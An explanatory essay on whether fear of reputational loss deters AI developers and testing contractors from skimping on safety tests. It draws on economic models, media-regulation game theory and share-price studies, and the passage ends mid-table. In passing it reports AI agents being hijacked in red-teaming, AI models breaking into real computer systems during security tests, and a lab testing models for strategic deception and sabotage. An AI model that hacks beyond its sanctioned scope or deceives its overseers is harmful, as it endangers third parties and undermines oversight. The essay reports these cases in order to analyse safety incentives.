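# Reputation as a deterrent to safety shortcuts by AI developers and their contractors

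## What a safety shortcut is and who could punish it

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and release artificial intelligence models. Before a release, they usually test whether the new model could help someone do serious harm and whether its safeguards hold, and they publish some of the results. Outsiders see little of this work, so a developer or its contractor can save time and money by testing less carefully than it says it does. Fear of a damaged reputation might stop it, because customers, staff and investors who learn of the lapse may take their business, labour or money elsewhere. Economists and legal scholars have studied that fear in many other industries and found it strong in some settings and close to absent in others.

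### What safety testing involves

Much of the testing measures what a model can do. Testers give it tasks in biology, hacking or long unsupervised work, sometimes with the safeguards removed so that refusals do not hide an ability. Other testers attack the safeguards themselves (red teaming). In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team found two new security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. Further analysis showed that the flaws, combined with a way of hijacking the agent, allowed an attack that worked about half the time. A team with less time might well have missed it.

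The developer then summarises the tests in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several ways outsiders contribute. Some run their own tests on an early version of the model. Others review the company's methods, usually because the experiments need computing infrastructure that few outsiders have. Specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and score how much it helped. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with earlier models and pre-release versions, according to Apollo's *Scheming research* page.

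An evaluator is any organization that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety claims. A contractor is an outside firm that a developer pays to do part of its work, such as testing or preparing data. Many evaluators are contractors, but not all. CAISI is a government institute, and some of OpenAI's outside assessors decline the payment it offers to all of them. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the result.

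### Shortcuts and mistakes

A safety shortcut means doing less safety testing, or doing it less carefully, than the firm promised or than good practice requires, in order to save time or money. Some invented cases:

- A developer's policy gives outside testers three weeks with each new model. A rival announces a launch, and the testers get five days.
- A contractor runs hacking tests inside a sealed network. Confirming the seal takes an engineer half a day, so the contractor checks it in January and never again.
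- A developer runs twelve tests. One result looks bad and would take a month to investigate, so the system card covers the other eleven.

Anyone who learns of the five days can compare them with the written policy. Nobody promised anything about the sealed network, so that case has to be judged by good practice, which is largely unsettled in AI testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards as nascent and reports that most evaluations run under confidential, one-off contracts. It also describes pressure on safety teams inside developers to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date, so the case of the shortened test is plausible.

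All the firms in these examples chose to do less, whereas a firm that makes an honest mistake meant to do the work properly and got it wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests involving an outside firm, Irregular. It later attributed this, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), to a misconfigured test environment. Carelessness can contribute to such an outcome even if no one wanted it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, that many security professionals would see the failure as "sloppy".

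Deterrence can reduce mistakes because a firm decides how much care to take. Suppose a contractor can spend $20,000 on an extra check that lowers the chance of a model escaping onto the internet from 3% to 1%. The check is worth buying if an escape would cost the contractor more than $1 million, since two percentage points of $1 million is $20,000. A contractor that expects an escape to cost it $5 million in future work will buy the check, while one that expects to lose $200,000 will not, even though neither intends an escape. *Reputation and Litigation* (Baker and Choi, 2018) analyses a market in which a firm's effort affects the quality of what it sells and consumers cannot observe that effort. Consumers can still punish bad results, which gives the firm a reason to try harder.

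Intentions still matter to outsiders because they help predict what the firm will do next. Legal scholar Shapira's *Reputation Through Litigation* (2016) lists what people want to know after bad news about a company: what top managers knew, when they knew it, and whether the lapse was isolated or typical of how the company operates. Outsiders will often have to guess the answers for AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they judged in January 2026 to be not yet feasible.

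### Reputation and the law

Reputational deterrence means that a firm avoids misconduct because it expects to lose business if others learn of it. Shapira distinguishes this from shame, which is other people's disapproval, and from guilt. A founder who insists on thorough tests out of conscience, and would do so even if no customer ever found out, is not responding to reputation.

Fines and lawsuits are another way to punish a firm, because a court can order it to pay even if every customer stays. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Any penalty OpenAI pays would be a legal cost, but if a bank read the complaint and moved its contract to a competitor, the lost business would be a reputational cost. Researchers usually estimate reputational loss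 by taking the firm's whole loss after exposure and subtracting fines, damages and the cost of repairs.

Legal investigations and lawsuits supply much of the information on which a company's reputation depends. They uncover internal e-mails that customers would otherwise never see, and Shapira argues that customers use this material to revise their first judgement of the company. Two other legal scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, propose abolishing product liability for widely sold goods, arguing that market forces already provide most of the deterrence. Shapira objects that those market forces would weaken without the lawsuits. Baker and Choi's conclusion also favours keeping the law involved. Higher damages lead to more lawsuits and also make every lawsuit that would have happened anyway more expensive, while a harsher reputational sanction doesn't have that second effect.

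### Who can withdraw what

A firm's reputation matters to it only through people who can stop giving it something.

| Audience | What it can withdraw | What may hold it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | Subscriptions and everyday use | Each is small and knows little about testing |
| Business customers | Contracts, some of them very large | Switching costs time, and rivals may test no better |
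| Employees | Their work, or their willingness to join | Pay, company shares and duties of confidentiality |
| Investors | Capital, or a high price for shares | They also profit from a faster launch |
| Governments as buyers | Public contracts | Political aims unrelated to safety |
| Other developers | Joint testing and shared projects | They may take the same shortcuts |

Business customers probably have the most power to punish a safety shortcut. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, brought in a large part of its revenue, and that losing even one could hurt the company (Associated Press, run by Boston 25 News as *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A contractor that tests models can be even more exposed, because its customers are the few developers, who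 see its work up close.

Governments can also stop buying on a large scale. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), which draws on the same filing. The Reuters account does not connect the order to poor testing, so it is evidence that a government can drop a developer, but not that governments do so over safety. Governments also have powers that ordinary buyers lack. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions.

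Other developers are the best-informed audience outside the firm. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, which few users could have done.

Most of these audiences are counterparties, meaning people or organisations that do business with the firm. A third party, such as a hospital whose network a badly contained model breaks into, does no business with the firm but can still be harmed by it. The hospital may sue or complain to a newspaper, but it has no business to withdraw, so the developer loses business over the shortcut only if someone else acts. A customer may leave out of self-interest because it now expects worse service, but leaving because of the harm to the hospital means taking on the trouble of switching for a stranger's sake.

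### The chain from shortcut to deterrence

For reputation to deter a firm from taking a safety shortcut, someone has to see the shortcut and trace it to the right firm, and an audience has to react. Shapira, summarising the book *Law and Reputation* (2020) for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, divides reputational sanctioning into the revelation, diffusion, certification and attribution of information. Those steps happen among outsiders. Deterrence also requires that, inside the firm, the people who chose the shortcut bear the consequences of the reaction and expected them beforehand.

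Safety shortcuts are hard to detect. In December 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model with a system card that mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run tests without disclosing them, and that outsiders had no way to know. Evaluators with inside access may not be free to report what they find. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing, and treat the contract's terms as confidential. The terms that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are looser. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.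 Apollo still cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Safety shortcuts are harder to trace to contractors than to developers. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes refer to outside evaluators only in general terms, and that some developers use evaluators without naming them. If an unnamed evaluator left a test environment unchecked, readers could blame only the developer.

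An audience that knows who is responsible may still react too much or too little. Shapira calls reputational sanctions noisy because customers know too little and dwell on whatever is most vivid. Newspapers and campaign groups also favour stories that sell or attract donors, while companies obscure what happened and shift blame to scapegoats. A dull but dangerous omission from a system card could easily draw less comment than an embarrassing chatbot reply.

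The loss must then fall on whoever chose the shortcut. Suppose an executive whose bonus depends on a June launch cuts testing short, and customers leave the following spring, after she has moved to another company. The shareholders bear the loss, and the shortcut was still worth it for her. Each weak link also lowers the chance of punishment further. If each of the first four links held half the time, independently of the others, only one shortcut in sixteen would lead to any loss for the decision-maker.

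Anthropic, at least, has acknowledged in its IPO filing that models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that this could lead to safety incidents and "reputational harm". But this is fairly weak evidence about how the company behaves. The risk section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, and companies that go public routinely list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Adding a risk to a prospectus also doesn't require any more safety testing.

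### Punishment without deterrence

A lost contract after a scandal shows that an audience reacted, but not that the prospect of losing contracts changed anyone's conduct. The firm in the scandal took the shortcut anyway, perhaps because it thought exposure unlikely or because it valued the weeks saved more than the contracts it expected to lose. Successful deterrence is much harder to observe, because a developer that considers cutting its tests and decides against it makes no news. A year without scandals could mean either that firms avoided shortcuts or that they hid them.

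Comparing what firms do provides better evidence. A new rule might make inspection results public for some firms but not others. If the firms under the rule then start taking more care, the prospect of publicity is a likely cause, provided nothing else changed for them at the same time.

With AI developers, something else has usually changed too. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and in November the company agreed to let four evaluators work inside its labs. ITPro attributes the agreement to political pressure and quotes OpenAI's reference to commitments under a White House accord. Mowshowitz writes that no one was forcing OpenAI to do it, and compares the agreement with a stronger pledge that its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September after Anthropic promised similar access. So OpenAI may have been responding to the government,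 or to a rival's promise because it wanted to look no less trustworthy. Either way, the agreement came after the break-in was public, so it does not show whether fear of exposure had made OpenAI's testing any more careful before that summer.

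## When a shortcut costs a firm more than it saves

A firm that cares only about money will take a safety shortcut if the saving is larger than the loss it expects. Call the saving s. The expected loss depends on d, the chance that someone outside the firm detects the shortcut, on a, the chance that they then trace it to the right firm, and on L, the value of the business that the firm would lose. Fear for its reputation stops the firm if

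s < d × a × L

The firm estimates all four numbers before it acts. A firm that wrongly thinks nobody will find out can take a shortcut that ruins it, and a firm that fears discovery may test carefully even though nobody would have checked.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can gain $10 million in extra sales and saved wages by cutting a model's tests short and launching three weeks early. Only a few employees and outside testers would know, so the developer puts the chance of detection at 10%. If the story came out, it sees an 80% chance that people would blame the developer rather than someone else, such as the contractor that ran the tests. If blamed, it would lose customers worth $60 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × $60 million, or $4.8 million. That is less than half the gain, so the developer cuts the tests short.

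| Change to the example | Expected loss | Does the shortcut still pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $4.8 million | Yes |
| Attribution becomes certain | $6 million | Yes |
| The business at risk doubles to $120 million | $9.6 million | Yes, just |
| Detection rises from 10% to 25% | $12 million | No |

Doubling any one factor doubles the expected loss, but some factors can rise further than others. Attribution is already at 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the expected loss by only a quarter. Detection could in principle rise tenfold, and anything above 21% is enough to deter this developer. Detection therefore matters most here, as it will wherever outsiders see little. For a contractor that no system card names, low attribution may be the bigger obstacle to deterrence. If attribution were only 20% in the example, detection would have to exceed 83%.

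The inequality also leaves out losses by firms that took no shortcut. Suppose a developer that tests carefully still has a 4% risk of losing the same customers over a false story. Cutting the tests raises its risk of losing them from 4% to 8%, which adds only $2.4 million to its expected loss. Wrongful blame weakens deterrence, as missed offences do, because it lowers the reward for behaving well.

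### Future profit as the stake

The $60 million is profit on sales the developer has not made yet. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) analyzed when the threat of losing such profits keeps firms honest. They imagined a market without courts, where managers put no value on honesty and every customer hears at once about any firm that cheats. In the terms above, d and a are both 1. Firms in this market still cheat if they sell at the ordinary competitive price, which only just covers their costs, because they earn nothing extra on future sales and so lose nothing when customers leave. They stay honest only if customers pay a premium and the present value of all future premiums exceeds the one-time gain from cheating.

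If a firm earns an extra π a year for ever and discounts the future at a rate r, the stream is worth π/r today. The condition for good behaviour becomes s < d × a × π/r. An extra $6 million a year is worth the $60 million in the example at a discount rate of 10%, but only $30 million at 20%. Expected growth raises the stream's value, and Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to keep it honest. If the $6 million grew by 6% a year, the stream would be worth $150 million at the 10% discount rate, and the developer would test properly. AI developers that expect fast growth may therefore have a lot to lose even while they earn little.

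The economist Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that good work has to sell above its cost, and the working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), shows how to calculate by how much. Let good work cost c and the poorest work on the market cost c₀. A contractor with a good name can do one poor job at the high price p, pocket p − c₀ and leave. Or it can keep doing good work, which earns p − c on every job, starting with this one, and is worth (1 + r)/r × (p − c) today. The second course is at least as profitable if

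p ≥ c + r(c − c₀)

Say a careful safety test costs a contractor $100,000, a careless one costs $40,000, and the discount rate from one job to the next is 10%. The client then has to pay at least $106,000, a premium of $6,000 over the cost of the careful test. This assumes the client always recognises a careless test before ordering the next one. Shapiro also considers buyers who notice poor quality only some of the time, and gives safety features as an example of something hard to judge even after purchase. If the client catches one careless test in ten, the necessary premium rises to $60,000. If it always finds out, but only after five jobs, the premium is about $37,000.

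A developer that awards its testing to the lowest bidder removes this premium. If bidding drives the price down to $100,000, the contractor has no future profit to protect, so the threat of losing future work would not deter it from taking shortcuts, even if the client had perfect information.

A firm may have more at stake than its premiums. Klein and Leffler argue that money a firm cannot recover if its customers leave, such as the cost of building a brand, works like collateral. A specialised testing laboratory might do the same for a contractor if no one else would pay much for the equipment, but a rented office and a few laptops would not.

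### Short horizons, races and empty bank accounts

The reasoning so far assumes that the firm expects to stay in business for a long time. If it knows it will close after three more years, the $6 million a year is worth about $15 million instead of $60 million, and the expected loss in the example falls to $1.2 million.

A closing date that customers know about is worse still. In its last year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it will cheat however much customers pay. Customers can work this out and refuse to pay a premium that year. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating the year before, so customers have no reason to pay one that year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the present. Klein and Leffler point out that this reasoning requires a definite date. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, premiums can still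 keep it honest most of the time. A contractor hired for a single project is in nearly the same position as a firm with a known closing date, unless it hopes for work from other clients who will hear how the project went.

A race to release first mainly raises s. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that firms invest less in safety when they race, because speed is worth more to them. The first developer to launch may win customers who later find switching inconvenient, and may secure scarce hardware, data or staff before its rivals. If these advantages made the three weeks worth $40 million instead of $10 million, the probability of detection would have to exceed 83% to stop the developer. The race may also lower L, since customers who find it hard to switch are harder to lose after a scandal.

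Askell and colleagues present racing between developers as a pessimistic scenario that requires at least a moderate advantage from going first. That advantage may be small, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that they often do better than the pioneers. The paper also cites work suggesting that a leader with a wide margin has less reason to trade safety for speed, which would make a close contest the most dangerous kind.

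They also raise a more speculative worry about very rapid progress. If one system could put its owner years ahead, the owner's reward would no longer depend much on what customers thought of the product, and competition might look more like a single round than a repeated game. Klein and Leffler's mechanism needs later rounds because that is when customers punish the firm.

A firm close to bankruptcy is harder still to deter. For example, a developer might have two months of cash left and investors who will fund another year only if it launches this month. Thorough tests would take three months, so if it ran them it would close and lose the future profits that were supposed to deter it from taking shortcuts. Cutting the tests would give it a chance of earning those profits, even with the risk of exposure.

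### Why the size of a disaster stops mattering

A firm cannot lose more than it has. Shavell (1986) applied this to legal liability in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 the same as one that creates a liability of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company can lose only $100 million. Shavell showed that under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays whether or not they were careful, a party with assets below a certain threshold takes no care. Above that threshold, care increases with assets.

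The same limit applies to reputation, since departing customers can at most reduce the firm's value to zero. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. A safety test that costs $200 million would lower the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The test is well worth running, because it prevents $1 billion of expected harm. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so the test saves it no more than $100 million in expected losses. It therefore skips the test, even if everyone would learn at once who was to blame. It would make the same choice if the harm were $10 trillion, because its own maximum loss would be the same.

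Fines, damages and lost customers together can't cost a firm more than it is worth. If a court has already taken everything the firm owns, losing customers costs it nothing more. This limit is much lower for contractors. For a testing firm worth $5 million, the same thousandth is $5,000, perhaps the cost of a few days of an engineer's time.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a party that took proper care pays nothing. Reputation could work the same way. Suppose the contractor from the earlier example, whose extra check lowers the chance of a model escaping from 3% to 1%, has a business worth $1 million. If clients abandon it after any escape, the check is worth $20,000 to it, as before. If they forgive contractors that made the check, the check removes the entire 3% risk of losing the business and is worth $30,000. But clients can do this only if they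 can see which contractors were careful.

An insurer can pay for more harm than a firm could, but a firm with few assets may well decide against buying insurance. For a firm with $30,000, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses that the firm would never have borne itself. If it does buy a policy and the insurer cannot observe how careful it is, the firm may take less care.

The argument so far assumes a firm that cares only about profit, which Askell and colleagues treat as a worst case and do not find plausible. A chief executive who worries about causing a trillion-dollar disaster may pay for the test even if it reduces profit. When potential harms far exceed the firm's value, prevention has to depend mainly on conscience and direct regulation.

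### A game with reliable and unreliable media

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed chance of detection, but that chance depends on whether anyone investigates and whether users listen. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which users' attention can change. Developers choose whether to make their product safe, at an extra cost c, and earn b whenever a user adopts it. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow either reliable or unreliable media. Reliable media judge a developer correctly with probability q, and their followers pay a small fee. Unreliable media are free and right half the time. Strategies that earn more than average spread through each population over time, as in models of biological evolution.

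A developer's earnings from one encounter with a user depend on how that user decides:

| The user | An unsafe developer earns | A safe developer earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopts nothing | 0 | −c |
| Adopts everything | b | b − c |
| Follows unreliable media | 0.5b | 0.5b − c |
| Follows reliable media | (1 − q)b | qb − c |

In the first three rows the safe developer is worse off by exactly c. Only users who follow reliable media make safety worth anything. With them, the safe developer wins the sale with probability q and the unsafe one with probability 1 − q, a difference of 2q − 1. If a share x of all users follow reliable media, safety pays when

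x(2q − 1)b > c

This has the same form as the first inequality, with c as the saving, b as the business at stake and x(2q − 1) in place of d × a. It also accounts for wrongful blame, because even reliable media sometimes condemn a safe product.

The main simulations used a media accuracy, q, of 0.9 and b = 0.4. If safety costs 0.1, it is more profitable than a shortcut only when more than 31% of users follow reliable media. If safety costs 0.2, the threshold is 63%, and above 0.32 no share of users is large enough. With the cost of safety at 0.1, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.7 also raises the threshold from 31% to 63%, the same effect as doubling the cost.

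In one set of runs, users gained 0.4 from a safe product, lost 0.8 from an unsafe one and paid 0.05 for advice from reliable media. With those payoffs, paying for the advice is a user's best choice only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, a user does better to avoid AI products altogether, and above it, to stop paying and trust every developer.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found repeating cycles in simulations. Reliable media attract followers, and developers turn to safety. Users then see little reason to keep checking and start to adopt everything. Unsafe developers exploit them, which makes checking worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. Full and lasting safety never appears, because it removes users' reason to stay alert. Something similar could happen with real developers if a few years without incidents persuaded customers to stop reading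 safety reports.

Some populations never enter the cycle. The researchers ran the model from 1,172,286 starting mixtures of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and no user adopting anything. In a separate example with a safety cost of 0.2, a population that started with 50% safe developers went into cycles, while one that started with 45% collapsed. Only a quarter of users in that example followed reliable media at first, far below the necessary 63%, so unsafe developers started with the advantage. The slightly larger group of safe developers probably lasted just long enough for enough users to start following reliable media.

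The researchers spaced their starting points evenly over every possible mixture, and nobody knows which mixtures resemble the real AI market, so the 38.6% is not a forecast. The collapse also isn't always permanent. When the researchers simulated 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a new strategy at random, the population repeatedly escaped from a state with no safety and no adoption.

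A more serious limit of the model is that unsafe products harm only the people who use them. Users follow reliable media to protect themselves, and developers respond because those users might not buy. If an unsafe product instead served its users well and harmed strangers, users who followed reliable media would pay the fee and sometimes miss a good product, but gain nothing. Self-interested users would stop following it, x would fall to zero, and developers would never profit from safety, however accurate the reporting was. Share prices after real corporate scandals show a similar gap between harm to customers and harm to outsiders.

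### Who pays for the investigation

In that model, the reliable media investigate by assumption. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from much the same group, lets commentators choose whether to investigate and adds regulators who can punish unsafe developers. A commentator gains standing from a correct recommendation and loses some from a wrong one. Investigating guarantees a correct recommendation but costs money. It is worthwhile if the cost is less than the product of the share of users who listen, the chance of being wrong without investigating, and the combined value of the standing gained and the loss avoided.

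Suppose everyone listens to a commentator whose guesses are wrong half the time, and who gains one unit of standing for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. Investigating is then worth one unit more than guessing, so the commentator will investigate at a cost of 0.5 units but not at a cost of 5, the two values Balabanova and colleagues used. If investigating costs too much or accuracy earns too little credit, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development spreads. The fear that restrains developers therefore depends on the reputations of the people who report on them.

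When commentators reported accurately on developers, the developers in the model chose safety even though the regulators did nothing. When commentators could observe only the regulators, hard regulation was still necessary, and the reporting helped by keeping the regulators at work. The first result depends partly on the generous assumptions that safety costs developers only an eighth of what they gain from a sale and that investigations are never wrong. If all commentators investigate, safety pays once 12.5% of users follow them, compared with 31% or 63% in the examples above.

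Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles. The language models' choices broadly matched the theory, with some exceptions when the commentators were watching the regulators. But the prompts stated every payoff for a single round, so the experiment mostly tested whether the language models could pick the option with the higher payoff. It is weak evidence of how real regulators or journalists behave.

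### When rivals cut corners too

In both media models, developers never compete for the same user, so nobody gains by launching first. OpenAI discussed competition between developers in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper by Askell and colleagues. It argued that each company might prefer a market in which everyone tests properly, but still rush its product out for fear that the others will launch first.

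The developer from the worked example can show why. Suppose that launching early would take $40 million of business from its one rival, that this is the only benefit of the shortcut, and that the expected loss of reputation is still $4.8 million. The developer's results, compared with a market where both companies test fully, are:

| | Rival tests fully | Rival takes the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
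| Developer tests fully | 0 | −$40 million |
| Developer takes the shortcut | +$35.2 million | −$4.8 million |

The developer is $35.2 million better off with the shortcut, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both cut their tests and each ends up $4.8 million worse off than if neither had.

OpenAI listed five things that make cooperation more likely. Four of them change the figures in this table: reducing what a company gains by being the only one to cut corners, reducing what it loses by being the only careful one, increasing the benefit when all companies are careful, and increasing the harm when none are. The fifth is trust that the others will also take precautions. With the figures above, trust doesn't help, because a developer that fully trusts its rival to be careful earns $35.2 million by cutting corners.

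Reputation can change that, because customers may punish a lone offender much more heavily than a whole industry that cuts corners. When only one company offends, they have a safer one to move to. Suppose the expected loss is $45 million for a lone offender and still $4.8 million if both offend. A developer would now lose a net $5 million by cheating while its rival tests fully, so it tests too, but it still does better to cheat if its rival cheats. It is therefore stable for both companies to test or for both to cheat, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

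Companies then have a reason to build trust with each other, and OpenAI suggested doing it through public safety commitments, joint work on benchmarks and openness about how much each company spends on safety. Promises alone would not be enough, since a company can promise three weeks of testing and do five days. Its rival also needs a good chance of detecting the broken promise.

Askell and colleagues also consider why firms in other industries, such as drug makers, don't keep cutting safety to compete with each other. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure together have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. In 2019 they judged all three to be weaker for AI. Reputation was only one part of the market pressure, so the drug industry's safety record is poor evidence that reputation alone would deter shortcuts.

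## Why markets punish harm to customers more than harm to outsiders

The business a firm would lose after exposure (L in the inequality) is hard to observe because few companies publish which customers left or why. Researchers mostly estimate it from share prices. A share is worth roughly what investors expect the company to earn for them in future, so if they think a scandal will drive customers away, the price falls before any leave. This method covers only misconduct that came to light, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance of detection.

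### From a falling share price to a lost reputation

An event study measures how far a share price moves after news breaks, beyond what the market's movement would explain. The researcher first uses earlier prices to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. A newspaper reports that the company has cheated its customers, and over two days its shares fall 4% while the market falls 1%. The shares would probably have fallen 1.2% anyway. The remaining 2.8% is the abnormal return, so the news cost shareholders about $280 million.

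A single company's share price can easily move that much because of a rumour or a broker's report, so researchers average over many events and hope that the unrelated movements cancel out. They also keep the period short. Flammer's study of environmental news, *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (2013), counts the day an article appeared in the Wall Street Journal and the day before, since the news may have broken before the previous day's trading closed. A longer period would catch slower reactions, but also more unrelated news.

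Only part of the $280 million is lost reputation. Investors also expect the company to pay fines, damages and the cost of repairs. And if it had exaggerated its profits, its shares were too expensive to begin with and would have fallen when the truth came out, even if everyone had forgiven the lie. Researchers therefore subtract both:

reputational loss = total loss in share value − legal and repair costs − correction of the inflated price

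Any error in the subtracted amounts carries over into the estimate of lost reputation. If a researcher puts the likely fine at $50 million when investors expected $150 million, $100 million of expected fines will be counted as lost reputation.

### When the victims are customers or investors

The finance professor Jonathan Karpoff has co-written several of the main studies. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 cases in which US regulators took action over false accounts. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when news of the misconduct came out. Applied to a company worth $10 billion, the average loss divides like this:

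| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction of the inflated price | 24.5% | $0.93 billion |
| Expected fines and settlements | 8.8% | $0.33 billion |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $2.53 billion |

The reputational loss was more than seven times the legal penalty. It is the future income the firm loses when investors, customers and suppliers change the terms on which they deal with it. For example, a lender might charge more interest, or a supplier might ask for payment in advance.

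These figures are a poor guide to what a developer would lose over a skipped test. When a company misstates its accounts seriously enough for a regulator to pursue it, every number it has published becomes doubtful, while a skipped test may cast doubt on only one product.

Fraud in general seems to follow the same pattern, though. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of work on pollution, reports that earlier research by the same economists found that lost reputation made up more than 90% of what firms pay for committing fraud.

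Companies have also lost share value when their products endangered customers. In 1985, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that makers of recalled drugs and cars lost much more in share value than the recalls cost, although later researchers disputed the result for cars. In 1989, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that an airline's shares fell after crashes that were its own fault, but not after other crashes. We would expect this if passengers are concerned with their own safety, since a crash the airline could not have prevented gives them little reason to switch airlines.

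### When the victims are strangers

Pollution mostly harms people who buy nothing from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, collected 478 violations of US environmental rules between 1980 and 2000. Mirova reports that share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when an allegation was first reported and 1.58% when formal charges were announced. These falls are much smaller than those after false accounts, and Karpoff and colleagues found that they were about the size of the legal penalties. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages had lost more share value. Neither the type of harm nor the cost of the clean-up made a clear difference.

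Fines or damages averaged $13.2 million in the 148 cases for which the economists had figures, and the cost of compliance or clean-up, where known, averaged $93.6 million. Together these came to an average of 2.26% of the violator's market value, while share value fell by an average of 0.62%. Possible reasons for the gap are that investors expected some of the costs before the first press report and that a few small companies with very large bills raised the average.

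If we leave out cases that the newspaper first reported only when they were settled, about a fifth of the lost share value (20.5%) was reputational, an amount the economists could not statistically distinguish from zero. A loss of that size could still matter to a large company. A fifth of a 1.69% fall is about 0.35%, or $350 million for a company worth $100 billion. With the 10% chance of detection and 80% chance of attribution from the earlier example, the expected loss would be $28 million, more than enough to deter a shortcut that gains $10 million. Polluters may therefore lose some business, but any such loss is too small for a sample of this size to detect reliably.

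Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis for the original period and confirmed its findings. In later cases, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational loss on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market values.

Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, tested whether fraud studies find large reputational losses only because researchers underestimate fines and other direct costs. They looked for events that create ill will but leave the firm's products, workers and suppliers unaffected. They found 73 in the Wall Street Journal between 1970 and 1992, all involving power or oil companies, and no significant overall effect on share prices. If the method routinely produced false reputational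 losses, some should have appeared here too. The result therefore supports both the fraud studies and the finding that harm to outsiders costs a firm little.

The same split appears in Britain. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied firms fined by the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange. On average, the firms' market value fell by almost nine times the amount of the fine. But share prices fell only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, not when it had harmed third parties. This evidence helps because the same two bodies punished both kinds of misconduct, whereas pollution and accounting fraud differ in many ways besides who gets hurt, including who enforces the rules.

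### Why customers react to some scandals and not others

Karpoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that customers have business to withdraw and outsiders don't. A customer who learns that a company cheats its customers learns that she is at risk too, and she can protect herself by leaving, or by paying less and checking more. She has reason to do this even if she isn't angry and no one organises a campaign.

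Outsiders harmed by a company, like the hospital in the earlier example, can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't its customers. If a steelworks poisons a river, the carmaker that buys its steel still gets the same steel at the same price, or perhaps a slightly lower one if the steelworks saves money on waste treatment. Investors can foresee that few customers will switch suppliers for the sake of the people downstream, so the share price falls by roughly the expected fine.

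Some customers do act on behalf of strangers, and Flammer describes a growing number of "green consumers" who change brands over the environment even when it costs them more. Her study is the main evidence here that investors have started to take such pressure seriously. She looked at 156 news reports of environmentally harmful behaviour by US listed companies and found that their shares fell by 0.65% on average. The fall grew over time:

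| Period | Average abnormal return |
| --- | --- |
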